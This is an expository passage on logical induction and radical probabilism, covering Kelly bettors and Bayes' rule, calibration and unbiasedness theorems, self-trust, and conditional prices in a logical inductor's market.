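A calculation also has a result, such as "this number is divisible by 7", and an agent could in principle condition on that. But a trader outputs only its orders, so the price may move before the market has assigned a price to the result. Calling the result a hidden observation raises the same difficulty as in the example of the roommate who worked out a digit of π.

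Newly admitted traders are harder to represent as hypotheses in a conditioner's prior. A conditioner's probabilities already take account of every hypothesis she will ever consider. The list does fix each trader's weight in advance, and one could think of that weight as a small prior probability, but on day 10 the algorithm has not simulated the eleventh trader, so that trader's orders have had no influence on the prices.

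A defender of conditioning could still describe each change afterwards as a Jeffrey update on the finest partition, but only if the probabilities are coherent before and after the change. The algorithm's prices may not be coherent.

That leaves changes in traders' budgets. Gains and losses in a market can shift the bettors' influence exactly as conditioning would, but only if the bettors follow a particular rule.

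### Bettors who follow the Kelly rule

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which each participant assigns a probability to an event and uses the Kelly rule to decide how much to bet. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of a bettor's wealth, which makes the wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. Someone who bet everything on each favourable gamble would have a higher expected profit, but would almost certainly go bankrupt eventually.

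Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens costs m dollars. If a bettor's probability p for the event is higher than m, the rule is to spend a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on tickets. If p is lower than m, she spends a fraction (m − p)/m of her wealth on tickets against the event. When every bettor follows this rule, supply and demand balance at a price equal to the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities.

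Suppose two bettors each own half of the money in the market, and their probabilities for an event are 0.8 and 0.4. The price is 0.6. The first spends half of her wealth on tickets for the event, and the second spends a third of his on tickets against it. Their shares of the total wealth are then:

| | Probability | Share before | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
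| First bettor | 0.8 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Second bettor | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

These are exactly the numbers that Bayes' rule gives. Someone who thought the two bettors equally likely to have the right probability, and then saw the event happen, would have a posterior probability for the first bettor of

(½ × 0.8) / (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4) = 2/3

If the bettors keep the same probabilities for a second event of the same kind, its price will be 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. The price has changed although neither bettor's probabilities have, because the first outcome transferred money between them. This transfer is how the market as a whole conditions on the outcome.

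Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of Kelly bettors. In a simulation, they gave 100 of them equal wealth and random, fixed opinions about how often a repeated event would occur. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, bettors with opinions near two thirds held most of the money. The distribution of wealth closely matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started by thinking all frequencies equally likely.

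They also show that the market does nearly as well as its best participant, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. They score each prediction by log loss, the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to what actually happened, so that lower scores are better. If L is the market's total loss over any number of rounds, Lᵢ is a bettor's total loss, and wᵢ is that bettor's initial share of the wealth, then

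L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

If two bettors start equally rich, the market's total loss exceeds the better one's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however long they bet. The proof resembles the one for the trading firm. A bettor who predicted much better than the market would multiply her starting wealth many times over, but she can't end up with more than all the money in the market.

The match with Bayes' rule depends on how much people bet. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated bettors who staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price depended too heavily on recent outcomes and kept fluctuating. Wealth was also spread more evenly than the Bayesian posterior, and its distribution did not exactly match the posterior of a Bayesian who had seen fewer rounds.

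The traders in the logical induction algorithm don't have to follow the Kelly rule or any other rule for sizing their bets. A Kelly bettor's influence changes after every outcome. By contrast, a trader that has lost 50 cents of a $1 allowance can keep placing the same orders if they are small enough, and a trader that has made large profits gains influence only if its program places larger orders.

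Kelly bettors also learn the outcome of each bet before they make the next one, whereas a ticket on a mathematical sentence may never be settled. Each bettor has a probability for the event, which is needed to score their prediction by Bayes' rule. Garrabrant and colleagues emphasise that their traders don't need one. The trader that trades φ against "not not φ" corrects the market's probabilities, but it has no probability for φ, so a proof of φ can't be used to score it by Bayes' rule.

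## Calibration and bias

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an agent is a logical inductor, her price for each sentence converges to a limit, which is $1 if arithmetic proves the sentence and $0 if it refutes it. On any given day, though, many of her prices are still in between. One sentence can't show whether 80 cents was a good price, because it is either true or false. But if she has priced a thousand sentences at 80 cents and 900 of them turn out to be true, her prices look too low.

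An agent is calibrated if, in the long run, about 80 per cent of the claims to which she gives probability 80 per cent turn out to be true, and the same holds for every other probability. Demski argues in *Radical Probabilism* that a rational agent whose 80 per cent claims come true 90 per cent of the time should eventually notice and adjust upwards, even if she has no hypothesis to explain the pattern. On the conditioning view, she may adjust only as far as her prior probabilities and her evidence require.

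### What a coherent agent expects of her own record

The conditioning view has its own theorem about calibration. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a forecaster who states a probability of rain each evening for the next day, finds out whether it rained, and conditions on everything she learns. A tester then picks out some of the days. The tester may use any rule that decides whether to include a day before its weather is known. The rule might include every day, only the days with a forecast close to 80 per cent, or only the days that follow a wet one. Let pₖ be the proportion of the chosen days up to day k on which it rained, and πₖ the average forecast for those days. If the number of chosen days grows without limit, then

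pₖ − πₖ → 0

with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own prior.

The reason is that, whatever has happened so far, she expects her next error to be zero on average. Her errors therefore mostly cancel, like wins and losses in a fair game. After 10,000 chosen days, she expects them to add up to about 50 at most in either direction, or an average error of half a percentage point.

A coherent agent is thus certain that she will be calibrated. This shook Dawid's confidence in the theory, because he thought no realistic forecaster would be so sure of her own record. Giving probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run conflicts with Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, that nothing that might really happen should be given probability zero.

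She also has no coherent way to correct a bad record. Suppose it has rained on only 20 per cent of the days for which she forecast 30 per cent, and tonight she arrives at 30 per cent again. She already took the whole record into account in arriving at 30, so if she changed her forecast to 20, she would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid accepts that recalibrating is incoherent but thinks a forecaster should sometimes do it anyway. He thinks she should treat her prior like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which its users would modify or discard if it kept failing. He admits that nothing guarantees that the incoherent process will give better forecasts.

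In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane defended coherence as a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, though she will soon find that she is wrong. A forecaster with the kind of prior Dawid describes must have decided in advance how she would respond to every possible record and every future discovery in meteorology. Nobody can do that, but someone who had would have no obvious reason to change her mind when she saw a record she had already considered. Kadane adds that no finite record contradicts a claim about the long run. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects calibration as a standard, arguing that a long-run frequency is irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event.

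These replies defend coherence, but a forecaster's actual record still depends on her prior. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes 1985) shows that no prior gives calibrated forecasts on every sequence. In its example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast x. The chance is x + ½ when x is at most ½, and 1 − x when x is higher. It then rains on 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and on 10 per cent of the days with a forecast of 90 per cent. However long this continues, the forecaster remains certain that her forecasts will become calibrated.

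A reasonable-looking prior can also fail in much less hostile weather. Suppose a forecaster treats the days as independent and thinks all frequencies of rain equally likely. After r wet days out of n, conditioning gives her a forecast of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If it rains every other day, her forecasts approach 50 per cent and she is calibrated overall, but she never learns that a wet day is always followed by a dry one. Foster and Hart (2023) use the same weather to show how little calibration requires, since a forecaster who says 50 per cent every day is calibrated, and so is one who alternates correctly between 100 per cent and 0.

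### How to bet on a biased record

For Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent has to correct a bias if an efficient trader could otherwise exploit it. Suppose again that 90 per cent of the sentences she prices at 80 cents are true. A trader that buys tickets on ten of them pays $8 and collects $9 on average, a gain of 10 cents a ticket. The strategy works without identifying which sentences are true or why so many are. The trader can lose money, unlike the bookmaker in an ordinary Dutch book, but it still exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its profits do not.

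The trader's orders push the price up. If its program places larger orders as it makes money, the price moves towards 90 cents, where the trader has nothing left to gain and stops buying.

The trader's possible losses are hard to keep bounded. If it buys a ticket every day and the deductive process has settled none of the sentences after 1,000 days, there may be a plausible world in which all the tickets are worthless and the trader is down $800. This possible loss would keep growing, and the algorithm's budget rule would stop the trader long before its profits came in.

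When the trader learns the truth of each sentence before it has to bet on the next, it can bet in proportion to its wealth, as a Kelly bettor does. Suppose it starts with $1 and buys a tenth of a ticket for every dollar it has. A true sentence multiplies its wealth by 1.02 and a false one by 0.92. Nine true sentences and one false one leave it almost 10 per cent richer. At that rate, its dollar grows to about $2.58 after 100 sentences and about $13,000 after 1,000. During a run of false sentences its bets shrink along with its wealth, so it never loses more than the original dollar.

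When proofs come late, the trader can hold at most one unsettled ticket at a time, or fractions of tickets that add up to one, so its open bets never put more than $1 at risk. Checking whether the deductive process has settled a sentence may also take too long for an efficient trader, so it runs the check for a limited number of steps each day and treats the sentence as unsettled until the check finishes. This trader has to pass up many profitable tickets, and its gains depend on whether the sentences it bets on are typical of the rest.

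### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about bias in a logical inductor's prices. Each theorem concerns the price on day i of the ith sentence in a sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …. An efficient program must be able to generate the sequence, and arithmetic must prove or refute every sentence in it. Let Thm(φ) be 1 if arithmetic proves φ and 0 if it refutes it.

A tester gives each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which determines how much it counts. There are two conditions on the weights. They must add up to infinity, so that the test never runs out of sentences. An efficient program must also produce a formula for each weight, built from prices up to that day in the same way as a trader's orders, so the weights vary continuously with prices. The bias after n days is

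Bₙ = Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ × (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Thm(φᵢ)) / Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ

Bias is the weighted average price minus the weighted fraction of sentences that are true. If sentences priced at 80 cents are true 90 per cent of the time, the bias is −0.10.

The recurring unbiasedness theorem shows that 0 is a limit point of Bₙ, meaning that Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0 on infinitely many days. If Bₙ converges, it converges to 0.

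The proof shows why the guarantee is no stronger. Suppose that Bₙ stayed below −0.10 from some day on. A trader could start on day 99 and buy 1/2,000 of a ticket on each sentence, adjusted for its weight, until it had bought one ticket in total. It would gain at least 5 cents, because its purchases would stretch over so many days that the first 98 hardly affected the average. Other traders could start later and buy even smaller fractions, and together they would exploit the market. The criterion therefore rules out a bias that stays on one side of zero forever. But if the bias kept swinging between positive and negative, some of these runs of purchases might lose money, so the criterion doesn't rule out such swings.

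Recurring calibration applies this to sentences in one band of prices. Take rational numbers a and b as the ends of the band. A sharp cut-off would not be continuous, so the weight rises from 0 to 1 over a small margin δᵢ inside each end:

wᵢ = max(0, min(1, (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − a)/δᵢ, (b − Pᵢ(φᵢ))/δᵢ))

The margins must be positive rational numbers that an efficient program can compute. With a band from 79 to 81 cents and a margin of half a cent, a sentence priced at 80 cents counts fully and one priced at 79.25 cents counts half. Provided that these weights add up to infinity, the theorem concerns the frequency of truth

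Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ × Thm(φᵢ) / Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ

This frequency always has a limit point between a and b, so if it converges, its limit lies between a and b. This follows from recurring unbiasedness, because the average price of the sentences that count is always between a and b.

Unbiasedness from feedback gives a stronger conclusion, that Bₙ itself converges to 0. It needs a strictly increasing function f that picks out the days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and these further conditions:

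- f(n) is greater than n, and a program can compute it in a number of steps polynomial in f(n).
- The tester gives positive weight only to sentences that come up on the days f picks out.
- A program can work out whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1).

The last condition lets an efficient trader learn the outcome of each bet before it makes the next. It can therefore bet in proportion to its wealth, so even a bias that recurs only occasionally would make it rich.

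Unbiasedness requires much more than calibration. An agent who prices 100 sentences at 80 cents when only 70 are true can become calibrated by also pricing 50 obvious theorems at 80 cents, since 120 of the 150 are then true. A tester who gives weight only to the obvious theorems will detect the bias. Similarly, if it rains on alternate days and a forecaster says 50 per cent every day, a tester who looks only at odd-numbered days will find the forecasts biased. Dawid's theorem also covers such tests, even when no computer could follow the rule for selecting forecasts. But he proves only that the agent expects to pass, whereas a logical inductor does pass, in the sense each theorem specifies, whatever the truths of arithmetic turn out to be.

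### When a bad record is no reason to change

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences for which sensible prices produce a terrible calibration record. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster is equivalent to the claim that the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even, where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. With the usual version of the function, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth is far too large to write out. An agent who cannot predict such digits should price each sentence in the later clusters at about 50 cents.

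Suppose she prices every sentence at 50 cents and the fourth cluster is true. Then at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or 90 per cent, and she looks far too cautious. If the fifth cluster is false, at most 1,111 of the first 11,111 are true, or about 10 per cent, and she looks far too confident. If the first three clusters are also false, the frequency of truth is between 40 and 60 per cent on only about 830 of the 10,000 days in the fifth cluster. If the fifth cluster were true instead, the frequency would stay above 90 per cent throughout the cluster.

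Demski's advice to adjust upwards would be wrong here. Suppose somebody tells the agent on day 1,111 that the fourth cluster is true, and she raises her price for the fifth to 90 cents. The thousand true sentences all repeat one fact, which has no bearing on the next digit. If she kept making such corrections, a trader could sell her one ticket at 90 cents each time and gain 40 cents on average.

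Using conditional probabilities might repair the test, because the agent could then get credit for knowing that if one sentence in a cluster is true, the rest are certain to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues object that people usually want the probability of the sentence itself. Recovering it for the nth sentence would mean combining conditional probabilities for 2^(n−1) possible histories, or 1,024 for the eleventh. Small errors in so many numbers would make the answer useless.

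### Sentences that look random

Another kind of theorem covers individual prices, not just their average. It applies when the agent has no efficient way to predict which sentences in a sequence are true. The digits of π are fixed, so sentences about them can be random only in the sense that a reasoner with limited time can't predict which are true.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted frequency of truth converges to p for every weighting a tester may use. In other words, nobody can efficiently pick out an infinite part of the sequence that is true more often than the rest, even by consulting the agent's prices. Their theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies says that if an efficient program can write the sentences down, arithmetic proves or refutes each one, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then

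Pₙ(φₙ) → p

For example, let the nth sentence be "The digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7." If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, which nobody has proved, the agent's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. Each sentence's price converges to $0 or $1, but this may take a very long time.

Suppose she kept returning to a price of 7 cents. A trader could buy at that price, hold no more than one unsettled ticket at a time, and gain 3 cents a ticket on average. About a tenth of its tickets must pay out in the long run, even though it has room to buy tickets on only a few sentences, because the number it buys on each sentence is itself a weighting that a tester may use. Pseudorandomness thus lets the trader do without quick feedback.

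The clusters are not pseudorandom in this sense, because their frequency of truth never settles. A more general theorem covers them by considering only patient weightings, which keep the total weight on sentences from day n to day f(n) below a fixed limit, for some function f like the one in the feedback theorem. If f(n) is late enough for the deductive process to have settled the nth sentence, no single cluster can dominate the test, however large. As long as the digits are unpredictable, the frequency of truth on every such test is one half, and the price approaches 50 cents. The general theorem also allows the right probability to differ from one sentence to the next.

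A logical inductor does not always correct prices that look biased. It will raise an 80-cent price if buyers can keep profiting from it, but it will leave sentences in the clusters at 50 cents even after a billion in a row have been true.

### Forecasting against an opponent

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, study how to guarantee calibration without a prior, treating forecasting as a game against Nature. For any forecasting method that does not randomise, some sequence of events makes its forecasts miscalibrated. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives a simple example in which an opponent sees each forecast and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

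A forecaster who randomises can stay nearly calibrated even against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. Suppose she tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 49 and 51 per cent, and her opponent must decide whether the event happens without seeing the toss. The event must then happen about equally often after each forecast. If it happens about half the time, both forecasts are nearly right, and if it happens more often, she can raise both. Foster and Vohra prove that a suitable random method brings the forecasts as close as one likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

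A logical inductor's prices come from a deterministic computation, and arithmetic contains sentences that act like an opponent responding to those prices. One example is χₙ, which is true if and only if its price on day n is below 50 cents. If a calibration test could sort these sentences exactly at 50 cents, the inductor would do very badly, because every sentence priced below 50 cents is true and every other one is false. But the test's weights must vary continuously with the prices, and the inductor's prices are so close to 50 cents that no permitted weighting can keep picking out only the true sentences. If one could, its bias would stay at −0.50 or lower forever, which recurring unbiasedness rules out.

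The same idea works outside logic. Foster and Hart (2015), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, and Finite Recall*, score forecasters by combining nearby forecasts, so that 49.9 and 50.1 per cent count as almost the same. They show that a deterministic method can guarantee a good score even if the opponent sees every forecast in advance. A forecaster can thus guard against the opponent either by randomizing its forecasts and hiding the result, or, as in logical induction, by being scored on a test that does not make infinitely fine distinctions.

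Work on random forecasts also shows how fast calibration error can shrink. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) give methods whose error after T forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so that a hundred times as many forecasts reduce it to a tenth, and they prove that this rate is the best possible in general. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems include no such rate. Foster and Vohra's forecaster deals with one sequence and sees each outcome before making the next forecast, whereas a logical inductor must meet its guarantees on every efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences at once, often long before it learns whether the earlier sentences are true.

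## Expected updates and conditional probabilities

The logical induction algorithm never uses the ratio formula, and its prices may change on a day when there is nothing to condition on. But some of the rules followed by an agent who updates by conditioning also hold for a logical inductor, at least approximately and in the long run. The simplest is that an agent's present credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

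A conditioner obeys this rule automatically. Before the conjuror's toss, the spectator's credence that the coin is two-headed is 1/2. It will be 2/3 if the coin lands heads, which has probability 0.75, and 0 if it lands tails. The expected credence after the toss is therefore 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 1/2, the same as before.

An agent who changes her mind by thinking can't rely on this calculation, because she may have no list of the propositions she might learn. *Radical Probabilism* therefore treats the rule as a basic requirement. For any claim H and any day m later than day n,

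Pₙ(H) = Eₙ[Pₘ(H)]

where Eₙ is the average according to her credences on day n. Demski thinks that the rule matters more to a radical probabilist than to a conditioner, because it is one of the few limits on how the radical probabilist may update.

### The betting argument

Suppose an agent's credence in H is 0.6 today, but on average she expects it to be 0.7 tomorrow. A bookmaker makes two trades with her:

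- He buys a $1 ticket on H from her for 60 cents.
- He sells her, for 70 cents, a certificate that pays whatever her price for a ticket on H turns out to be tomorrow.

Tomorrow the bookmaker sells the ticket back to her at that day's price, q, and uses the money to pay what he owes on the certificate. He keeps the 10 cents he made today, whatever q is. If she had expected her credence to fall, he would have reversed the trades.

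Unlike Lewis's Dutch book for conditioning, this one needs only the two prices that the agent quotes today, so the bookmaker can use it even if nobody can foresee her updates. He exploits the gap between these prices, which are for what will be the same amount of money tomorrow. Demski points out that the bookmaker doesn't make money by reaching tomorrow's opinion before she does.

If the agent is about to take a drug that she expects to make her nearly certain of H, the bookmaker can make the same trades, but she would be foolish to become nearly certain of H today just to stop him. Demski answers that a radical probabilist trusts the results of her own thinking, not simply whatever she believes next, and the drug would interrupt that thinking. This seems right, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because people have no exact description of their own thinking and can't always tell its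 proper continuation from an interruption.

### Estimating one's own prices

A logical inductor's reasoning has an exact description because a program computes the market. The price of φ on day 1,000 is therefore a definite number, and the agent can be uncertain about it in the same way as about a digit of π.

To estimate such a number, she needs a notion of expected value that works even when her prices are incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a quantity X that arithmetic proves to have exactly one value, between 0 and 1. On day n, the agent's expectation of X is

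Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")]

Suppose that on day 10 she is sure that X is either 0.3 or 0.7 and thinks the two equally likely. The first three sentences cost $1 each, the next four cost 50 cents each, and the last three cost nothing. The total is $5 for ten sentences, so her expectation is 0.5. The more familiar method, which multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results, can fail if she has not yet worked out that X has only one value. If she were nearly certain both that X is 0.6 and that X is 0.7, that method would give an expectation of about 1.3.

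She also has to know what her current prices are. An agent might price φ at 65 cents today and yet offer tickets on "today's price of φ is between 60 and 70 cents" for 10 cents. The introspection theorem rules this out in the long run. Take any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, with bounds aₙ and bₙ that may depend continuously on prices, and let ψₙ be the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ". For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that:

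- If the price of φₙ is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ.
- If the price is outside the bounds by at least δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ.

This holds because a trader's orders may refer to the day's prices, so the trader doesn't have to compute them. It can choose to buy tickets on ψₙ only on days when the price of φₙ is inside the bounds, which means that ψₙ is true. If ψₙ were often cheap on those days, the trader would exploit the market. The theorem gives no guarantee when the price of φₙ is within δₙ of a bound, because the trader has to change its order gradually there.

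### No expected net update

The rule about later credences is now a theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call no expected net update. For each day n, let m be a later day that a program can find in a number of steps polynomial in m. It might be day n + 1 or day 2ⁿ. Then, for any efficiently computable sequence φₙ,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)") → 0

as n grows. So the agent cannot go on pricing sentences at 60 cents while expecting to price them at 70 tomorrow.

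The proof resembles the bookmaker's trades. On day m the agent knows her own price for φₙ, so she gives about the same value to a ticket on φₙ and a certificate that pays that day's price. Buying one and selling the other therefore makes a bundle worth about 0. A theorem on preemptive learning extends this back to day n. If the prices of a sequence of bundles will always reach some level later, then in the long run they are already near or above that level on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy the bundles early and sell them after the rise. The same holds for falls, so the bundle is worth about 0 on day n as well.

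The theorem allows large changes. If the agent prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents and will compute the digit tomorrow, she expects the price to become either $1 or $0, but she doesn't expect it to rise on average.

### Trusting a later price

The rule that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's is weak by itself. Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of 60% today and thinks she is equally likely to give it 30% or 90% tomorrow. The average is 60%, as the rule requires. But she might also think that tomorrow's probability will have no connection with the truth of φ, as if she were going to set it by tossing a coin. Her probability for φ today, conditional on either value tomorrow, would then still be 60%.

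A conditional version of the theorem excludes this. It uses a weight wₘ between 0 and 1, which depends continuously on the prices up to day m in the way a trader's orders do. For any efficiently computable sequence of quantities Xₙ,

Eₙ("Xₙ × wₘ") − Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ") → 0

In the example, let Xₙ be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Let the weight be 1 if the price rises to 90 cents and 0 if it falls to 30, changing gradually in between. The second term is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The first term is the agent's price today for a ticket on "φ is true and its price rises", so this ticket should also cost about 45 cents. She thinks a rise is 50 per cent likely, so her probability for φ given a rise is 0.45/0.5, or 90 per cent.

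An agent who thought tomorrow's price uninformative would sell the same ticket for 30 cents. A bookmaker could buy it from her, then sell her a certificate for 45 cents that pays 90 cents if the price rises. If it rises, he can sell the ticket for 90 cents and use that to pay her. If it falls, both the ticket and the certificate are worthless. In either case he keeps the 15-cent difference between what she paid him and what he paid her for the ticket.

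Garrabrant and colleagues use the conditional version to prove a self-trust theorem. Let pₙ be a probability, and let the weight be 0 if the price of φₙ on day m is pₙ or less. Above pₙ, the weight rises steadily to 1 over a small margin δₙ and then stays there. With Xₙ equal to 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise,

Eₙ("Xₙ × wₘ") ≥ pₙ × Eₙ("wₘ")

apart from an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows. This follows because the later price is above pₙ whenever the weight is positive. Dividing both sides by the expected weight gives a rough interpretation: if the agent supposes that she will later give φ a probability above p, then on that supposition her probability for φ is at least p now. She may think φ unlikely today. If she supposes that she will one day be more than 95 per cent sure of it, her answer should still be at least 95 per cent.

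### Why exact self-trust fails

A simpler rule would be

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) = p) = p

Demski calls this strong self-trust. It implies that present credence equals expected future credence. It holds in Skyrms's version of radical probabilism, but Demski warns that it is too strong in general.

The exceptions are sentences about the agent's own prices. Let φₙ be true if and only if its price on day m is below 50 cents. If the agent supposes that this price will be exactly 50 cents, strong self-trust requires her to give φₙ a probability of one half. But φₙ is false on this supposition, so its probability should be 0.

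Supposing only that the price will be at least 50 cents doesn't help. This supposition is equivalent to the denial of φₙ, and the price of φₙ is close to 50 cents, so the agent's probability for the supposition is about one half. But arithmetic refutes the sentence "φₙ is true and its price on day m is at least 50 cents", so the price of that sentence is close to 0 in the long run. Her probability for φₙ conditional on the supposition is therefore about 0. This is the right answer, so a rule that made her answer "at least one half" would be wrong.

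The self-trust theorem avoids the problem because its weight changes gradually. Suppose pₙ is 49 cents and the margin is half a cent. The agent expects the later price to be very close to 50 cents, so the weight will almost certainly be 1. A weight of 1 doesn't tell her whether the price will be above or below 50, so she gives φₙ a probability of about one half, which satisfies the theorem. Now suppose pₙ is 50 cents. Whenever the weight is positive, φₙ is false, so the left side of the inequality is 0. The right side approaches 0 too, because the agent expects the price to exceed 50 cents by only a tiny fraction of the margin, if at all. The theorem still holds, but dividing by the expected weight no longer gives a useful conditional probability.

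This failure is also a problem for a suggestion Skyrms described, that an agent can represent any change of mind as conditioning on a proposition about her new credences. If she reached a price of 50 cents for φₙ on day m and then conditioned on "my price for φₙ is exactly 50 cents", her new price would be 0, so conditioning on that proposition cannot represent the change that brought her to 50 cents.

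### Conditional prices

An agent can also condition on an ordinary mathematical sentence ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional prices by the ratio formula, but with a cap:

Pₙ(φ|ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ) if Pₙ(φ and ψ) < Pₙ(ψ), and 1 otherwise

The cap is needed because the agent may not have learned how "and" works for these sentences. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio would be 1,200 per cent. The definition also gives a value when the price of ψ is 0.

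Conditional prices satisfy a strong theorem, even though they don't look trustworthy. If the market is a logical inductor for some theory, then the sequence P₁(·|ψ), P₂(·|ψ), P₃(·|ψ), … is a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. All the theorems about logical inductors, including those on bias, therefore apply to conditional prices. The agent can also condition on a list of sentences that grows by one each day, if an efficient program can generate the list. For example, she could start with a logical inductor that has no mathematical axioms and turn it into one for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on its axioms.

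To prove the theorem, one converts any trader that could exploit the conditional prices into a trader that exploits the original market. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 60, so that the conditional price of φ is 50 cents. Whenever the first trader buys a ticket on φ at this price, the second buys a ticket on "φ and ψ" and sells half a ticket on ψ. Each half of the deal comes to 30 cents, so it costs nothing to enter. In dollars, it pays:

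| | ψ true, φ true | ψ true, φ false | ψ false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought on "φ and ψ" | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Half a ticket sold on ψ | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Total | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

This is a bet on φ at 50 cents that is called off if ψ is false. When the ratio is above 1, the cap prevents the second trader from copying a purchase exactly, so it stops buying. It misses no profit, because the first trader would be paying a full dollar for its ticket. A trader's formula also can't divide by a price that may come arbitrarily close to 0, but if ψ is consistent with the theory, ψ's price stays above some positive number on all but finitely many days.

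### After a proof of the condition

The theorem concerns the prices an agent would get by calculating the ratio every day. It does not imply that when the deductive process outputs ψ, her next price for φ will equal the previous day's price conditional on ψ, so it does not show that a logical inductor updates by conditioning.

Let φ be a conjecture that costs 40 cents, and let ψ be a lemma that would help to prove it. As before, ψ costs 60 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30. The conditional price of φ is 50 cents given ψ and, if the prices are coherent, 25 cents given its denial. Suppose the deductive process is going to settle ψ overnight and that the market will take full account of the result by tomorrow. A conditioner who learned nothing else would then price φ at 50 or 25 cents. A logical inductor might price it at 65 cents after a proof of ψ, perhaps because a trader that favours φ finished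 a long calculation during the same night. The agent's prices might have these possibilities:

| What happens overnight | Probability | Conditioner's next price for φ | Logical inductor's next price for φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of ψ, and other changes favour φ | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Proof of ψ, and other changes count against φ | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Refutation of ψ | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average price is 40 cents in both columns, as the theorem "no expected net update" requires. The conditional version of the theorem also applies, with a weight that is close to 1 when tomorrow's price of ψ is close to $1. It implies that the logical inductor's expected price for φ, given a proof of ψ, is about 50 cents. The conditioner expects the same average, but she knows the price will be exactly 50 cents.

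A move to 65 cents violates rigidity, since the price of φ given ψ has itself risen from 50 cents. But rigidity still holds in a weaker form, because in the long run an agent who supposes that ψ is true does not expect her conditional price for φ to rise or fall on average. This follows from the fact that conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added, so the "no expected net update" result applies to them too.

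This excludes systematic departures from conditioning. Suppose that in an efficiently computable sequence of conjectures and lemmas, whenever a lemma was proved, the price of its conjecture moved to 15 cents above its earlier conditional price. A trader could enter the deal in the table of payoffs before each result and sell its holdings afterwards. After a proof, the ticket on "φ and ψ" would be worth about 65 cents and buying back the half ticket on ψ would cost about 50, for a gain of 15 cents. After a refutation, the trader would break even. By holding one such bet at a time, it would exploit the market. The theorems allow a single jump to 65 cents because it gives no trader an unlimited profit.

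The calculation changes if the agent is unsure *when* a proof of ψ will appear. If lemmas like ψ tend to have short proofs when the conjectures they support are true, a proof by tomorrow would be stronger evidence for φ than the truth of ψ alone. Her expected price for φ given such a proof might then be 65 cents. As in the case of the three cups, a conditioner can handle this by conditioning on the proof's arrival as well as on ψ. That doesn't help if the price moved only because some traders used up their budgets.

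### Learning from observations

Conditioning works best for evidence from the physical world. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce such evidence by adding symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, with no axioms about them. For example, bᵢ might mean that the ith coin toss lands heads. Arithmetic can neither prove nor refute these sentences, so the agent has to learn about them by observing tosses and conditioning on the results.

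She can learn this way only if she hasn't already ruled out what she is going to see. Let P∞(φ) be the limit of φ's price over time. By the non-dogmatism theorem, P∞(φ) is above 0 unless the theory refutes φ, and below 1 unless the theory proves it. If the price of a sentence the theory doesn't refute converged to 0, a trader that kept buying it as the price fell would exploit the market.

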